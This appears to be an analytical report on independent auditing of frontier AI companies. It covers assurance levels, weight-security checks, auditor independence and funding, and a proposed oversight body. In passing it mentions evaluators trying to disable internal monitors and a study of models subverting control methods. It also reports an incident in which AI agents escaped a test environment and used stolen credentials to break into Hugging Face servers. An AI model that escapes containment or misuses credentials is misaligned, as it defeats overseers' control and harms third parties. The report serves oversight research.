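Frontier evaluators are better than accredited certifiers at finding out whether a safeguard works. METR's researcher learned how strong Anthropic's internal monitors were by trying to disable them. A certifier would normally have checked that Anthropic had a procedure for monitoring its agents and records of following it, both of which could have been in order even if the monitors were easy to fool.

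Frontier evaluators are also more likely to publish unfavorable findings, as METR did about Anthropic's risk report. A company that fails its first ISO/IEC 42001 audit gets no certificate, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that never applied.

Both practices express uncertainty poorly. A certifier's disclaimer is the same whether the auditors looked at four records or forty. METR's reviewers gave their "best guess", which is honest but hard to compare from one review to the next. Accredited laboratories have to estimate the uncertainty of their results, but that would be much harder for a judgement about hidden misalignment.

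### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. The levels don't measure the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
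| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal documents about it | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, incident records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not lying | $1 million or more |
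| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

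The costs are rough guesses. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but only audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4 have a good chance of catching deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

The January 2026 paper judged that the best existing practice had reached only AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The few who saw a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks with it, and they could often ask only a limited number of questions. Some developers changed the model during the test without telling the evaluators. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's trial risk report among the first audits at AAL-1, though METR had to rely on Anthropic for most of the underlying facts.

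Some newer projects go further. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced on 16 November, that places staff from METR and three research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for a team of six to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. The team will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of its models, and examine whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

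Four months is long enough for AAL-2, and the work inside the company fits that level too. But an AAL-2 auditor also checks how the company makes decisions in practice and confirms that customers get the same model she examined. Apollo's questions cover neither.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that the weights of its best model are protected from theft. The auditor first has to make the claim specific, for example that only 40 employees can read the full weights, that the company keeps them in two data centres, and that an alarm would stop anyone who tried to copy them out.

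At AAL-1, much of the auditor's access does not help her check this claim, because she cannot learn from a model's answers who can copy its weights. She reads a summary of the security measures, interviews a manager and gets a signed statement that the number is 40. She should notice if the company's documents contradict each other. If they don't, she can report that she found no obvious gap, but she has not confirmed the number.

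An AAL-2 auditor has months to request a sample of access logs, read about past security incidents and talk to the engineers who handle the weights. She also brings in penetration testers, who try to break into the system with the company's permission. The logs from one data centre show 65 accounts with access, because the company never closed the accounts of people who changed jobs. After the company closes these old accounts, the auditor still has to assume that the other data centre is no worse and that the company has told her about every copy of the weights.

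At AAL-3 she can look anywhere, and she finds a third copy that engineers put on a research cluster for an experiment. A thief could have stolen the model from there even if the first two data centres were perfectly secure. Because she stays for years, she also sees new copies as engineers make them. She relies on the monitoring tools being accurate and on nobody having tampered with the chips before they arrived.

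An AAL-4 audit assumes the company may be lying, perhaps to keep investors from learning of a theft. Several teams that share no staff or tools check logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They inspect data centres without warning, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report missing weights. The result is still an AAL-4 finding if the auditors conclude that a foreign intelligence agency could get in.

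Many claims about theft would fail at the first step because they don't say who the thief is. Security that stops a criminal gang may not stop a government. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen, and think there have probably been other thefts the public doesn't know about.

### Why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible

The biggest obstacle is completeness. At the higher levels, an auditor has to know that nobody has left out anything important, and an omission can be as small as one employee carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

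Compute accounting is one partial solution. The auditor compares what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for 99% of their time over 90 days. The missing 1% equals 90,000 days of work by one chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third of the amount at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The records therefore rule out a very large secret training run, but not the removal of safeguards from an existing model, which takes far less computing and would easily fit in the missing 1%.

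Companies also have good reason to keep secrets, because the information that would convince a sceptical auditor is often what a competitor or a spy would most want. Zero-knowledge proofs could help by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing for practical use on large models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a simpler method, running tests inside locked-down hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in use.

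Continuous monitoring is the remaining problem, since an engineer can switch off a safety filter in seconds. US nuclear regulators address a similar problem by stationing inspectors at plants. Six METR staff are to get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, which is a step in that direction.

Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They said both dates were uncertain. The lower levels depend more on permission and money, so a developer that wants an AAL-2 audit has less reason to wait.

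### Payment and access

Accredited certifiers depend on their clients for money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, so it is financially more independent than an accredited certifier. But it depends on developers for access. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited to examine the next model, and American law would not require the company to invite anyone else.

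Charging for the work would also threaten a specialist firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If a specialist firm worked only for the six companies that signed the accord, and each paid the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees. That exceeds both limits, even though the firm would have every possible client. A large accounting firm would avoid this problem because it has many other clients.

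Developers can also shape an assessment through its scope and the rules on publication. In September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is normal in computer security, where early publication would help attackers. But the principle needs a deadline, or a company could delay publication for as long as it claimed to be working on a fix.

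OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November pilot falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the promise, but is glad the pilot exists and approves of all four organisations. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, which may well be true, because those commitments are weaker than Altman's promise.

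Other evaluators should copy the term in Apollo's agreement that lets its team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to show the team something important, readers can at least find out that the evaluation has a gap.

### A small pool of experts

The people who can assess frontier models mostly know one another. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. By their estimate, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20.

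Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of a security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

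Critics have singled out some evaluators for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI. Outside assessment also depends partly on philanthropy, and a donor who gives money because AI seems dangerous might be disappointed by a finding that it isn't. Funding from a developer would create the opposite pressure. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different evaluators and different findings.

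These ties don't show that anyone's findings were wrong. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work, which is plausible. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be.

If METR applied a two-year wait like the one for certifiers, its recruit from Anthropic could not help review Anthropic until late 2028. That would be a long time to go without the recruit's scarce knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but do not lead it. They would also bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they own.

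### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor also depends on the employees who answer its questions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. News outlets reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

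Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

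OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

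Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company must be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not explaining itself. But staff who don't know what a colleague did wrong may decide it is safest to tell assessors as little as possible. The three wrote in a joint letter that the episode was making employees afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI might use the episode to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing outside auditors' access. METR is part of the November pilot, so OpenAI did not end that work.

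A written agreement could prevent some disputes like this one by listing what staff may show an assessor, naming someone who can approve anything else, and protecting employees who follow it. OpenAI seems to have seen the need, since its rules for the pilot include sections on discussions with employees and resolving disputes.

### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

The best evidence that rules on payment and assignment change what auditors find comes from the Gujarat experiment. Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Auditors hired by the factories themselves reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would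 help the client most.

In the second year, the researchers also paid the auditors under the new rules more for accuracy. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the rules mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. The experiment can't show which rule mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Paying auditors from a central fund, for example, might have done little without the repeat measurements.

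The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for frontier AI. Two teams can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare numbers, but two teams that review the same risk report may disagree because one is biased or because the question is difficult. Narrower work would be easier to repeat, such as an attack on a particular safeguard or a count of the accounts with access to the weights.

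### Overseeing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would write standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It would be a non-profit separate from government, though government would approve its standards, and it could pay staff more than the civil service does. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep it from serving the industry.

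Its most valuable power would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams often reached different conclusions, buyers and regulators would know to put less weight on either. But the body would have to hire from the same few hundred people, at least at first, and would need new laws to have real power. The paper also acknowledges that financial auditing still has conflicts of interest despite the reforms that followed Enron.

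Tiered accreditation would help ensure that auditors are competent, but it would not change who pays for audits. Auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity or information security. A company that claims its weights are safe from theft would need an auditor qualified in information security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let universities supply some of the missing staff.

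Pooled payment would deal with that directly. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires the auditors, or insurers could pay for the audits. A company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the Illinois law covers, could fund a $1 million AAL-2 audit with 0.2% of that revenue. Assigning auditors is harder than funding the audits. If only three organisations can do the work, and one of them has just hired someone from the company, only two are left for random assignment. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a particular scheme but wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The companies that signed the accord will still hire their own auditors.

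Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate findings, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for ordinary losses, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Nobody could insure the full cost of an epidemic, so an insurer would have less reason to pay for a deep investigation of that risk.

Continuous monitoring would deal with results that go out of date. An audit report would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety filters, and would lapse when one of them changed. Auditors would review slow-moving areas such as management once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor the rest. Daily automatic checks might have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers much sooner. People would still have to agree on which changes matter, so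 that a trivial edit, such as correcting a typing error in a prompt, didn't make the report lapse.

Even with all of this in place, an excellent audit would not make anyone safer if it answered a trivial question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

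### Is it too early for accreditation?

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. But Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and rules that favoured accredited firms would bring it business. Desai also warns against evaluators who helped design the controls they assess, yet praises the AICPA's scheme with AIUC, which helps clients close gaps before it certifies them. Schellman is one of the auditors for AIUC-1.

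The same caution applies to Brundage and colleagues. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a founding member of the evaluators' forum, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and AIUC. They would all have more work if their proposals became law. Their arguments may still be sound, but this is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain, such as the economists who worked in Gujarat.

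One valid objection to accreditation is that it could freeze immature methods. A committee that takes three years to revise a standard can't keep up with models that change every few weeks. If regulators had accredited evaluators two years ago to run a fixed set of biology questions, those evaluators might still be reporting scores on tests that every leading model now passes easily.

The objection is much weaker against rules on conduct. Whatever tests it uses, an evaluator can disclose its funding, refuse pay that depends on the result, and state what it was not allowed to see. Accreditors can also check how an evaluator validates its methods without telling it which methods to use, as they do for laboratories that design their own tests. Singapore's one-year term for accredited testers limits the damage if an early choice turns out badly.

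The worry that accreditation favours large audit firms is harder to answer. These firms can handle the paperwork, and they have enough other clients to stay under any limit on income from one company. An organisation of 20 people might spend much of its time proving its competence. If accreditation pushed such organisations out, the remaining auditors would be good at checking records but poor at eliciting what a model can do.

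Brundage and colleagues would let a large firm lead an audit and hire specialists for the technical parts. That could work, provided the specialists can publish their own findings. Otherwise the lead firm, which has the relationship with the client, could soften them. A respected firm could also put its name on work that a subcontractor did almost alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest having lead auditors sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.
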